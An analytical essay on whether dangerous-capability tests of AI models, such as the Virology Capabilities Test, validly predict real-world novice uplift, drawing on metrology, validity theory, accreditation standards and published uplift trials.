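Testing experts disagree about whether validity is a fact about a test or a judgement about evidence. Michael Kane, an educational testing theorist, asks testers to state how they will use a score and to argue for that use. They must re-examine the argument if the use changes. This closely resembles laboratory validation. The psychologist Denny Borsboom holds that a test is valid if the property it is meant to measure exists and differences in that property cause differences in the results, whatever evidence anyone has. Mari and colleagues are closer to Borsboom, and suggest that a definition based on evidence is more legal than scientific. A validation file has the same limitation, because an assessor could reasonably accept its evidence even if the test measures the wrong thing.

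Maul, Mari and colleagues argue in *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features* that measurement deserves public trust because people know how much they can rely on it, even when they can't rely on it much. This is probably the best reply to the worry about false assurance, because the regulator would have no reason to be overconfident if the laboratory reported a very large uncertainty about uplift.

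### Putting a number on vagueness

Definitional uncertainty, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from a loosely defined measurand, might let a laboratory include construct validity in its report. JCGM notes that any change in the detail of a definition changes the definitional uncertainty. Mari and colleagues connect it to the gap between intended and effective properties. For example, a thermometer touches one part of the water in a container, but the user may want the temperature of all of it. If the laboratory treats the water as uniform, the result is more widely useful but less certain, because some parts are warmer than others. The laboratory can avoid this uncertainty by defining the measurand as whatever the thermometer responds to, but the result then applies only to that place and moment. The narrow definition of the virology score avoids definitional uncertainty similarly.

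"Meaningful help for novices" is much vaguer. It doesn't specify who counts as a novice, what other help they have or how far they must get. Suppose a laboratory runs an uplift trial on one model and analyses it using four reasonable definitions, which give an uplift of 4, 9, 14 and 21 percentage points. The standard deviation of these figures is 7.3 points. If chance differences between participants add a standard error of 5 points, the usual rule for combining independent uncertainties gives:

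√(7.3² + 5²) = 8.8 percentage points

Running the trial with four times as many people would halve the 5 points, but would reduce the total only to 7.7. Agreeing on a definition would reduce it much more. Metrologists have not settled whether to combine definitional uncertainty with the other components, as here, or treat it as a floor. Either way, the laboratory could never claim an uncertainty below 7.3 points.

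This calculation was possible only because the laboratory had four definitions and a result for each, and it leaves out any vagueness that nobody thought of. Mari and colleagues are "not aware of any generally applicable technique" for such calculations, and they observe that testers in the human sciences usually quantify reliability but seldom validity. Maul and colleagues add that vague definitions in these fields create a large definitional uncertainty that usually stays implicit.

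Metrology's rules let a laboratory base a standard deviation on degrees of belief when it has no statistical sample, so the laboratory could ask experts for a number. But the experts might have little evidence, and their figure would look as reliable as the others in the final calculation. Caban instead offers a formula, a three-layer model meant to make construct validity computable for automated tests of AI agents. To use it for uplift, somebody would still have to measure the inputs.

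Redefining measurement uncertainty might make unquantified doubts easier to report. According to *Measurement uncertainty redefined*, metrologists met online in July 2025 to discuss defining it as the doubt about a quantity's true value that remains after measurement. A laboratory could express some of that doubt in words. But "meaningful help" may not have a true value until someone defines it.

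Even a perfect definition of uplift would not establish how well the virology score predicts it. Maul and colleagues' account of indirect measurement describes this problem better than definitional uncertainty does, because the temperatures of part of the water and all of it are the same kind of quantity, while a test score and uplift are not. A laboratory can calculate an object's weight from its volume and density because it knows the formula that relates them. For test scores and uplift, it would have to estimate a formula from trials and include the prediction error in its uncertainty.

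A laboratory can therefore estimate definitional uncertainty only when it can list the competing definitions and get a result for each. Otherwise, it has no total uncertainty to compare with the target uncertainty, and it should conclude that it has not validated the test for judging uplift.

### Two validation files for one test

Eurachem's *Planning and Reporting Method Validation Studies*, a supplement to its main guide, recommends that laboratories plan the whole study before they start experiments. The plan should set a target value for each performance characteristic and explain how the laboratory will judge whether the method is fit for purpose. Two laboratories could follow this advice with the same 300 virology questions and produce very different validation files. The figures in the table are invented.

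| | Narrow file | Broad file |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Report the share correct | Decide whether the model gives novices meaningful help |
| Requirements | Scores are repeatable and the marking is right | The same, and scores separate models that help novices from models that don't |
| Studies | Ten runs on each of three models; experts re-mark 300 answers; a blank run with empty answers; five rewordings of the prompt | The same, and an expert review of what the questions cover; uplift trials on at least 14 models; a comparison of two versions of one model, trained with and without virology |
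| Acceptance limits | Standard deviation between runs of at most 1.5 points; experts agree with at least 97% of marks; the blank scores zero; rewording changes the score by at most 2 points | The same, and a score of 50% or more flags all of nine models that help and none of five that don't; both score and uplift are lower without virology training |
| Scope statement | "Share of correct answers, question set version 2, no internet access, one attempt per question" | "Flags models likely to raise novices' success at a stand-in laboratory project by 10 points or more over internet search. Could miss up to 30% of such models. Not validated for other tasks." |

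The laboratory needs only some computer time and a few expert markers to complete the narrow file. It wouldn't have to check whether the model had memorised leaked answers, because a memorised answer still counts towards the share correct. In the broad file, the same leak would be a serious interference, since it could raise the score without making the model more helpful.

The broad file has to start with a definition. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the proper order as turning a loose concept into a systematic one, then designing and validating the test against it. Here the laboratory and the regulator might agree to define "meaningful help" as an increase of at least 10 percentage points, over internet search alone, in the share of people with no laboratory training who complete a harmless project in eight weeks. Experts would then check whether the questions cover the stages where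 novices usually fail.

The uplift trials are the most important part of the broad file, and their outcome needs construct validity too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise people's scores through superficial fluency, and that a trial may record only the part of a task that AI makes easier. If the laboratory graded novices' written reports, for example, the model might improve the writing but not the experiments, so it would be safer to check whether the experiments had worked. Comparing the questions with another question set would cost less than trials, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that indicators may agree because they share the same bias.

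Training two versions of a model, one with virology data and one without, resembles spiking, in which chemists add a known amount of a substance to a sample and check that the method detects it. If the version without virology training scored lower but gave novices just as much uplift, the questions would be measuring knowledge that novices don't need.

The acceptance limits determine how many models the laboratory needs. If the test missed 30% of the models that help novices, it would flag nine helpful models in a row with a probability of 0.7⁹, or 4%. Flagging all nine would rule out a miss rate of 30% or more at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate of 10% would take 29 helpful models, all flagged, and ruling out 1% would take 299. The laboratory also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a test that flagged every model would pass. If the test wrongly flagged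 half of the unhelpful models, it would clear five unhelpful models in a row with a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3%. These calculations assume that the models are a fair and independent sample, so nine versions of one company's model would be much weaker evidence.

The broad file is possible in principle, but few laboratories could pay for a good one, because each model needs its own group of novices. If 20% of people succeed with internet search alone, a trial needs about 290 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Testing fourteen models with a shared comparison group would take more than 4,000 people, each doing eight weeks of laboratory work. A laboratory that could afford trials on only three helpful models could rule out only miss rates above 63%, even if the test flagged all three.

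### Who writes the intended use

Either laboratory could present its file as validation. Each file contains an intended use, requirements that suit that use, evidence that the method meets them and a statement of fitness. An ISO/IEC 17025 assessor would have no obvious reason to reject the narrow file. Whoever writes the intended use therefore largely determines whether accredited validation includes construct evidence.

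If the laboratory writes the statement of intended use, a narrow version is far cheaper. The AI company might also prefer a narrow version if it is paying for the test and only needs a figure to publish. ISO/IEC 17025 requires the laboratory to consider its customer's needs, but that customer may be the company, not the regulator who later reads the report. Auditors have better terms for these roles. ISAE 3000, an international standard for audits of non-financial matters, distinguishes the party that commissions an audit from the intended users who rely on it (Brown, 2026, *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*).

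The regulator could set the intended use herself by accepting results only from tests validated for deciding whether a model gives novices meaningful help. She could also define meaningful help and set a maximum miss rate. The narrow file would then be no use to her, just as a method validated only for measuring nitrogen in water, to use JCGM's example, would be no use to a hospital testing serum. Some guidance for evaluators already asks for construct evidence, but the definition of validation doesn't require a laboratory to choose a use that needs it.

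The laboratory should also commit to the intended use before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the uplift trials went badly, it could change the use to "report the share correct", leave out the trials and present the remaining data as a successful validation. Eurachem's advice to plan first would prevent this only if someone outside the laboratory had seen the plan.

The fit-for-purpose view is therefore right that validation can include construct evidence. But people who expect validation to give false assurance can reply that laboratories usually won't include this evidence unless somebody makes them, and the cost of including it suggests they are right.

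### Is capability a quantity?

A more basic objection is that nobody has shown that capability can be measured. The psychologist Joel Michell defines measuring as comparing a quantity with a unit, so in his view only quantities can be measured. Length is a quantity because, for example, two rods laid end to end have a length equal to the sum of their lengths. Michell complains that psychologists assume the attributes they study are quantities without testing whether they are. AI evaluators make the same untested assumption. A model that answers 60% of the virology questions correctly has twice as many right answers as one that answers 30%, but it may make no sense to say that it has twice the capability.

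Uher (2021), in *Psychometrics is not measurement*, argues that psychometrics, the statistical study of psychological tests, only models data and doesn't measure anything. Uher accuses psychologists of switching between treating an attribute as whatever their statistical procedure produces and treating it as a real thing that the procedure reveals. An AI evaluator would make this mistake by defining virology capability as the test score and then explaining a high score by the model's virology capability.

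Maul and colleagues reply that Michell's condition would also exclude many accepted measurements in the physical sciences. The Mohs scale, for instance, only puts minerals in order of hardness. People could once only put temperatures in order, too, and temperature became a quantity after scientists developed thermometers and a theory of heat. JCGM's 2021 draft of the next vocabulary would count properties that can be compared "only by order" as quantities.

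A broader definition of "quantity" won't help if models can't even be ranked by capability. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the theoretical basis for ordering AI attributes can be tenuous. One model might be better at explaining laboratory procedures and another at working out why an experiment failed, and there might be no fact about which has more virology capability overall.

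The broad file mostly avoids this problem, because the laboratory never has to establish how much capability a model has. It finds uplift by counting people and taking the difference between two shares. It then has to show only that models scoring above 50% tend to help novices and models scoring below 50% don't. Food laboratories do something similar when they validate tests that report only whether a bacterium is present. The objection is more damaging if a laboratory uses a straight line to predict uplift from scores, since this assumes that each extra point adds the same uplift. The regulator also cares about tasks beyond the one harmless project, and extending the result to them means relying on a construct again.

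Results from different laboratories are also hard to compare. Maul, Mari and Wilson, in *Intersubjectivity of Measurement Across the Sciences*, explain that two results are comparable only if they refer to the same scale, which physicists ensure by tracing their instruments to shared standards. Such standards are much rarer in the human sciences. If two laboratories use different virology questions and both report 60%, the figures may mean different things. A shared trial protocol could be a common reference, provided the laboratories also agreed on what counts as meaningful help.

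### Can laboratory assessors judge construct evidence?

Assessors who visit testing laboratories know about repeatability, calibration and record-keeping, but few are likely to know much about construct validity or trials with human participants. They might not notice that the "novices" in a trial were biology students, or that the questions did not cover the stage at which most people fail.

Brown, who founded the AI audit firm BABL AI, describes a similar problem in audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Auditors could check the platforms' procedures, but there were hardly any criteria for judging how their algorithms behaved, so each audit firm developed its own. Brown also thinks that the people best able to evaluate AI often lack training in assurance, and that people trained in assurance often lack the skills to evaluate AI. Brown's firm trains AI auditors,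 so it would benefit if others accepted this view. The platform audits were also not ISO/IEC 17025 assessments, but a laboratory assessor reviewing a broad validation file would face much the same difficulty.

Accreditation bodies already use technical experts for particular fields, and could hire the specialists they need in psychological testing and clinical trials. Limits fixed in advance would make the assessors' job easier, because almost any competent assessor can check whether a test flagged nine models out of nine. Judging whether nine models were enough, or whether the harmless project was a good stand-in, is much harder. If an assessor misjudged either, the broad file could mislead the regulator more than the narrow one, because its scope statement would include a claim about novices that the accreditation body had approved.

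## The case for accrediting the laboratory and reviewing the method separately

If laboratory assessors are poorly placed to judge construct evidence, separate reviewers could judge it while the accreditation body assesses only the laboratory's competence. The virology laboratory could then keep its accreditation even if the reviewers rejected its question set.

### Validity belongs to a use of a score

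The theory behind this split comes from educational testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validity is a judgement about how well evidence supports the interpretations and actions people base on scores. Messick (1995) restated in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is "not a property of the test". A score depends on the questions, who is answering them and in what setting. Whether it means the same thing for other people or in other settings is therefore always an empirical question, so validation is never quite complete.

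Kane (2013) argued in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* that more ambitious claims need more support, and that validating an interpretation doesn't validate a decision based on it. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* gives the example of an examination that shows whether medical students reason well enough to pass a paediatrics placement. The evidence for that use would not justify using it to license paediatricians to practise independently.

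This argument shows that a laboratory's competence and a method's validity are different questions, but one body could still answer both, so the case for separate reviewers also needs practical reasons, such as scarce expertise or conflicts of interest. Under the theory, each entry on a list of valid methods would have to name a use. This rules out the simplest kind of separate review, in which a panel lists the virology test as valid and laboratories then use it for any purpose.

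Not everyone accepts the theory. Borsboom's causal definition makes validity a property of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the two positions as complementary, because Borsboom's concerns what validity is and Kane's concerns how to establish it. Reviewers need a way to establish validity under either position, so the proposal doesn't depend on which is right.

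### From a score to a decision

Kane breaks the reasoning from a test to a decision into four inferences, which *Validation of educational assessments* explains for medical educators. An examiner marks a performance, treats the marks as a sign of how the person would do across the whole test setting, assumes this reflects performance in real life, and bases a decision on it. The table shows these inferences for a model that answers 180 of 300 virology questions correctly.

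| Inference | Claim | Evidence needed | Can the laboratory check it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The model really did answer 180 questions correctly | Experts re-mark the answers; a blank run scores zero | Yes |
| Generalisation | It would get about 60% on similar questions | Enough questions, fairly sampled, that the model hasn't seen before | Mostly, but it may need the company's training records |
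| Extrapolation | It would raise novices' success by at least 10 percentage points | Uplift trials on many models | Only if it runs trials as well as the test |
| Decision | The regulator should restrict it | A judgement about the harm prevented and the cost of restrictions | No |

Test scores may not generalise, even to new items collected in the same way. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous set of labelled photographs, by copying the original collection procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. Stable rankings are enough to show whether image recognition is improving, but they are much less useful to a regulator who requires extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50%, because a slightly different set of questions could move the same model across that threshold.

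Kane warns that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another, so a weak extrapolation remains weak however precise the score is.

The fourth inference involves values as well as evidence. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek objects that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether people should use it for a given purpose. On that view, method reviewers should stop after extrapolation. They could tell the regulator how much uplift to expect from a model with this score, but she would have to decide how much uplift is acceptable.

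### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply this thinking to claims about AI. They first ask whether a claim is about a construct or something an evaluator can measure directly, and then whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about or something else. The answers determine which evidence matters most.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond. If a developer claims only that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, the test measures this directly, and the developer mainly has to show that the questions cover those subjects and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about answering scientific questions in general, the developer also needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on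 other scientific questions. They found no such evidence in the paper that introduced the test. A claim about general reasoning needs the most evidence, but nobody had compared GPQA scores with scores on other tests of reasoning, and it was unclear whether a high score reflected reasoning or memorised knowledge.

The virology score could support a similar series of claims. The claim "This model can answer questions like these" requires little beyond good coverage of the subject. "This model would help novices complete a harmless laboratory project" can be tested in a trial, so it mainly requires evidence that scores predict the trial results. Nobody will test "This model would help someone build a weapon" in an experiment, so an evaluator would have to argue for it through a construct such as practical virology skill, which requires the kind of nomological network that Cronbach and Meehl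 described. Salaudeen and colleagues say no explicit network of this kind exists for AI, and a separate reviewer would face the same gap as the laboratory.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief by some of the same researchers, reduces the method to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the evaluator test, and do the two match? A regulator could ask these without specialist help and would often find that the test does not match the claim, but would need specialists to judge a test that might.

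Those specialists would have some discretion. Messick did not insist on any single kind of evidence. When small samples or poor outcome measures make a criterion study impractical, testers can rely more on other evidence, as long as the whole argument is convincing. A reviewer might therefore accept three uplift trials and a good explanation of why novices fail, rather than require fourteen trials. That would make validation affordable, but the result would depend much more on the reviewer's judgement.

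### Separate institutions for validating methods

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for separating laboratory accreditation from method review. Independent verification organisations would be licensed bodies that check whether AI systems meet set requirements, and several US states have begun to legislate for them. Kalkar and colleagues address AI evaluation of every kind and think the field concentrates too much on catastrophic risks, but their arrangements for methods would suit a dangerous capability test equally well.

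They argue that an evaluator may apply a method properly even though the method cannot support the intended claim. They cite ISO/IEC 17025 on this point, although that standard makes laboratories responsible for validating their own non-standard methods. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the work among four kinds of body:

- A standards body would set minimum requirements and list approved methods. Evaluation criteria would be split into those that evaluators can already check and those that still lack a reliable method.
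- Validation institutions, such as university laboratories or NIST, would study the methods and publish their materials, protocols and findings so that others could repeat the work.
- The evaluator would justify its choice of method for the question it has been asked.
- An oversight body, which would never run evaluations itself, would inspect the evaluator's work and decide whether the justification is good enough.

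Supporters of reviewing the method separately point to precedents outside AI, including reviews of the scientific foundations of forensic methods and the US nuclear regulator's guidance on checking computer models of reactor accidents against experimental data.

Evaluators would also have to disclose when no validated or sufficiently reliable method exists for a question. A laboratory asked whether a model gives novices meaningful help might have to report the model's virology score and state that it knows of no validated way to infer uplift from that score. This disclosure requirement is probably the most useful part of the proposal in the short term, because it costs almost nothing and needs no new institution.

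The oversight body would add method validity to the licensing process in stages. At first, it would check only technical expertise, knowledge of the field and documented quality management, which it can already assess. As validated methods appeared, evaluators would have to use them to keep their status. Kalkar and colleagues favour this order because neither the criteria for validating methods nor the institutions to apply them exist yet. They set no date for the later stage. Until then, evaluators would have official recognition while using unvalidated methods, which is the risk described by people who worry about false assurance. The disclosure rule would be the main protection against that risk.

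Other parts of the plan address problems with leaving validation to the laboratory. Evaluators would record the question, the intended use and the proposed methods before testing, and justify any later changes. This would prevent a laboratory from quietly narrowing the intended use after a disappointing trial. AI companies would pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluators and spend part of the money on reusable methods. Two of the paper's authors run a project that develops shared evaluation methods, so they might benefit from this spending.

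The separation is only partial. Validation institutions would produce the evidence about methods, but the oversight body would judge both the evaluator's competence and the evaluator's justification for its method. The oversight body would therefore need some of the expertise that laboratory assessors lack, though judging whether a published validation study fits the case is easier than judging a new study from scratch.

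### Gaps between the two reviews

An obvious objection is that both bodies may deny responsibility. The laboratory can say that validity was the reviewers' job, and the reviewers can say they never approved how the laboratory ran the test.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains how this can happen even if everyone does good work. Suppose one study finds that a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it has the relevant texts, and another finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an AI research tool. Together these figures suggest that the lawyers' final memos are reliable. But neither study measured how often the tool misses an important case. If it does so in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the memos will be wrong.

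Reynolds recommends finding such gaps by describing the start and end of each inference in five respects: the system, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If a validation institution had studied the virology test on models with internet access and the laboratory ran it on models without access, a clerk could spot the gap by comparing the two records.

Other failures survive that comparison. Suppose each novice asks a model for advice once, and the laboratory finds that the model gives sound advice 90% of the time. A validation institution has found, across many models, that 30% of novices who get sound advice complete the project, compared with 5% of those who get bad advice. Combining the two gives an expected success rate of:

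0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 27.5%

If 20% succeed with internet search alone, the uplift is 7.5 percentage points, which is below the regulator's limit of 10. But this model might explain things unusually clearly, so that 50% of the novices who get its sound advice succeed. The true rate would then be 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 45.5%, and the uplift 25.5 points. Both studies could be accurate and the two records could match, so only someone who knew that clarity mattered and checked it would notice the error.

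Somebody therefore has to be responsible for the whole argument. Salaudeen and colleagues write, "Validity cannot be outsourced." Kalkar and colleagues' oversight body is a natural candidate because it would see both the validation evidence and the laboratory's work, but its mandate would have to include checking how the two fit together.

### What the regulator reads

Two reviews also produce two documents, and the regulator may see only the laboratory's certificate. *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity* observes that discussion of validity has mostly concerned the interpretations and uses that test developers intend. People seem to have assumed that the Swiss AI label covered qualities it doesn't. If they make the same mistake with a laboratory's certificate, a separate report on the method will help only those who read it.

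Kalkar and colleagues would require a public statement for every evaluation, with set sections on its scope, result and limitations. The simplest remedy would be to put the method's status next to the score in that statement, in words that are hard to misread, such as "Competent laboratory, method not validated for judging uplift". In this respect, separate judgements could be safer than a single certificate, which gives an assessor no obvious way to say that a good laboratory used a poor test.

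### Keeping up with new models

Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading AI companies. The harmless laboratory project in the earlier example takes eight weeks, not counting the time to recruit the novices and analyse the results. Reviewers who required new uplift trials for every model would therefore fall behind the releases.

Reviewers would have to approve a method for a range of models, and that approval would be useful only if evidence from older models held for newer ones. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to revise or retire methods when new evidence reveals missed behaviours or mistaken assumptions, but they don't say how often anyone should check. If approval lasts until someone withdraws it, a slow reviewer leaves the regulator relying on a method that may no longer work. If approval expires after a fixed period, the regulator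 may go without an approved method for a while, but will know that it lacks one.

Slow review is not peculiar to a split, since a laboratory that validated its own test would need the same eight weeks.

### How much difference the split makes

In practice, splitting laboratory accreditation from method review differs from broad fit-for-purpose validation mainly in who runs the uplift trials. If five laboratories each ran the fourteen-model trials described earlier, they would need more than 20,000 people in total. Under the split, one validation institution could run the trials once, and each laboratory would only have to show that it could carry out the test properly.

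ISO/IEC 17025 already allows something very similar, because a laboratory that uses a standard method unaltered only has to verify it. If a recognised body validated a virology test for judging uplift and published it as a standard method, laboratories could adopt it under the existing rules. The two views would then lead to nearly the same arrangement.

When there is no evidence about uplift, the regulator would also learn much the same thing from broad fit-for-purpose validation as from a split between accreditation and method review. Under broad validation, the laboratory would have to admit that it had not validated the test for assessing uplift. Under a split, it would disclose that the method was unvalidated but keep its accreditation for running the test.

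The choice matters more when evidence exists but is hard to judge. A laboratory that has paid for its own trials has more reason than an independent institution to interpret them generously. But a laboratory that runs both the test and the trials is more likely to notice when the two use different prompts. While trials are this expensive and so few people can assess them, sharing the work through a separate institution is probably better, provided one body must check the whole argument before the regulator relies on it.

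## Do test scores predict measured uplift?

The result of an uplift trial is the closest thing a dangerous capability test has to a reference value. If researchers had dependable trial results for enough models, they could plot each model's test score against its uplift and see how closely the two are correlated. Such trials used to be very rare. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with one. Several more have appeared since.

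### How an uplift trial works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory, which the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with AI (77 people) or without it (76). People who choose to use AI might be keener or better at finding information than people who don't. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a large gap in success must come from the AI or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how much luck is likely to contribute.

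Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. The AI group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Active Site blocked the other group from using all known AI tools, including the AI summaries above search results. Anthropic has explained that trials need this kind of comparison because, although evaluators judge an AI's knowledge against an expert's, they should judge its usefulness against the most accessible alternative, the internet.

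The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five harmless tasks, which together stood in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and nobody could help them. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed the three central tasks. The researchers registered it before the trial began, so they could not later pick the most striking outcome. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

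An outcome like this can be scored without an answer key, because the cells in a sample are either alive or dead. Unlike a score on a question set, it also reflects everything that happens between a model's answer and a finished task, including the questions people forget to ask and the advice they misunderstand.

### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The public question set closest to the regulator's concern is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio released in 2025. Each question presents a practical problem from virology research and between four and ten statements about it. In the usual format, the model scores only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Ho and Berg (2025) discuss the test in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI. They explain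 that the questions often rely on knowledge people pick up in practice and that the designers meant the answers to be impossible to find online. They consider the test much more informative than two other common sets, one consisting largely of textbook-style questions and the other including a part that asks models to find errors its designers planted in published procedures.

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts in early 2025. Anthropic used the experts' average as a threshold in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report published with the model, but considered the test saturated because an older model had already exceeded that threshold. A few weeks later, Ho and Berg called it one of the few unsaturated tests, since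 models were still far from 100%. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the test could still measure improvement but Anthropic's threshold no longer separated one leading model from another.

It's also unclear why the experts' average should be the threshold for a decision about novices. SecureBio's questions come from experts and use technical terms. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can make good use of a model's advice because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer, while novices may be able to do neither.

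### Mid-2025 models on paper and in the laboratory

By the summer of 2025 the leading models had outscored the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Active Site chose the models for its trial partly by their scores on it. In the laboratory, 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. If AI made no difference to growing cells, chance would still give the AI group a lead at least this large about 6% of the time.

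AI probably helped a little. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results, and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. The AI group also had more people complete the step than the comparison group did for 21 of the 22 recorded steps.

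In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices computer-based tasks and many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions from six written tests, switching between AI and internet-only work from task to task. Another 47 people, who could program, typically attempted one coding or design task each. The difference between AI and internet-only work was much larger than in the laboratory. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices answered 5.1% of questions correctly with the internet alone and 27.7% with AI, which was higher than the experts' score.

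Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4 tested planning, which falls between answering quiz questions and doing laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed scheme. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The table collects these results.

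| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Difference in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Correct answers, a similar test on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Average mark for a written plan (Claude Opus 4) | 25% | 63% | +38 | Anthropic |
| People who succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 | Hong and colleagues |
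| People who completed the three central laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | Hong and colleagues |

The gains on written tasks are all larger than the gains in the laboratory. The trials differed in their participants, length and marking, so the kind of task can't explain all of the differences between rows. But the models were of the same generation, and several were identical, so a regulator who had predicted laboratory uplift from the written results would have greatly overestimated it.

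The contrast is smaller than some summaries suggest. Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure next to the laboratory result. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers with AI divided by the same ratio without it. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of roughly three and a half times. The starting point was also very low. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement in a four-statement question would get the question right about 6% of the time (one in 16), and much less often with ten statements.

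The computer-based results also can't validate the Virology Capabilities Test, because the outcome was the novices' score on that test. If a model answers the questions well, novices can raise their scores by copying its answers. Of the trials in the table, only the laboratory trial clearly has the independent outcome that criterion evidence requires.

Records from the laboratory trial suggest why models with high test scores provided so little uplift. At one stage participants had to choose the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with AI made their first requests sooner than those without it, but the two groups were right about equally often. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

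### Do higher-scoring models help more?

A test could greatly exaggerate how much every model helps and still rank the models correctly, so poor laboratory results for one generation of models don't prove that the test is useless. To check the ranking, researchers need separate trial results for several models. Hong and colleagues can't supply them, because people in the AI group could use whichever models they liked and switch between them. All of those models also scored highly on biology tests, so the trial had no weak model to compare them with.

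Anthropic has come closest to testing whether scores predict uplift, by running the planning trial with three of its models and giving all three several other tests. Uplift here means the average mark with the model divided by the average mark without it.

| Model | Uplift in the planning trial | Rank on the Virology Capabilities Test | Score on a long virology agent task | Weapons questions answered better than experts |
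|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.53 | Second | Lowest | 18 of 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.70 | Third | 0.55 | 17 of 33 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.53 | First | 0.83 | 17 of 33 |

The Virology Capabilities Test ranked Opus 4 correctly but reversed the trial's order for the other two models. The weapons questions barely distinguished the models, and Anthropic warned that the marking was unreliable. Only the agent task, which involved designing sequences and laboratory procedures, gave the same order as the trial. This is weak evidence in the task's favour, because a random ranking of three models would match the trial one time in six.

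The uplift figures are uncertain too. Anthropic reports average marks of 25% ± 13% for the control group and 63% ± 13% for the Opus 4 group. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the ratio of 2.53 has a standard error of about 0.5. The gap between 1.53 and 1.70 is therefore too small to establish which Sonnet model helped more, especially as Anthropic had tested the older one in an earlier round. Anthropic had decided beforehand to accept an uplift of up to 2.8. Opus 4 was below that limit, but not by enough for Anthropic to rule out the higher risk level.

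Later trials are larger or involve newer models, but they don't settle the question either. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 527 non-experts that Amazon ran with one unnamed model before the model's release. Each participant wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some worked without the model, some used it from the start, and some wrote a plan without it and revised the plan with it the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least 10% of the marking scale. They found material uplift only for radiological plans.

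Amazon's experts also rated the quality of the model's instruction, which is much like marking its answers directly. They judged 69% of the chemical material and 68% of the radiological material to be at expert level or better, but the model materially improved the plans in only one of those two areas. Another measure, based on technical and instructional words in the model's replies, was between 96% and 98% in all four areas, so a regulator could not have used either measure to tell where the uplift was.

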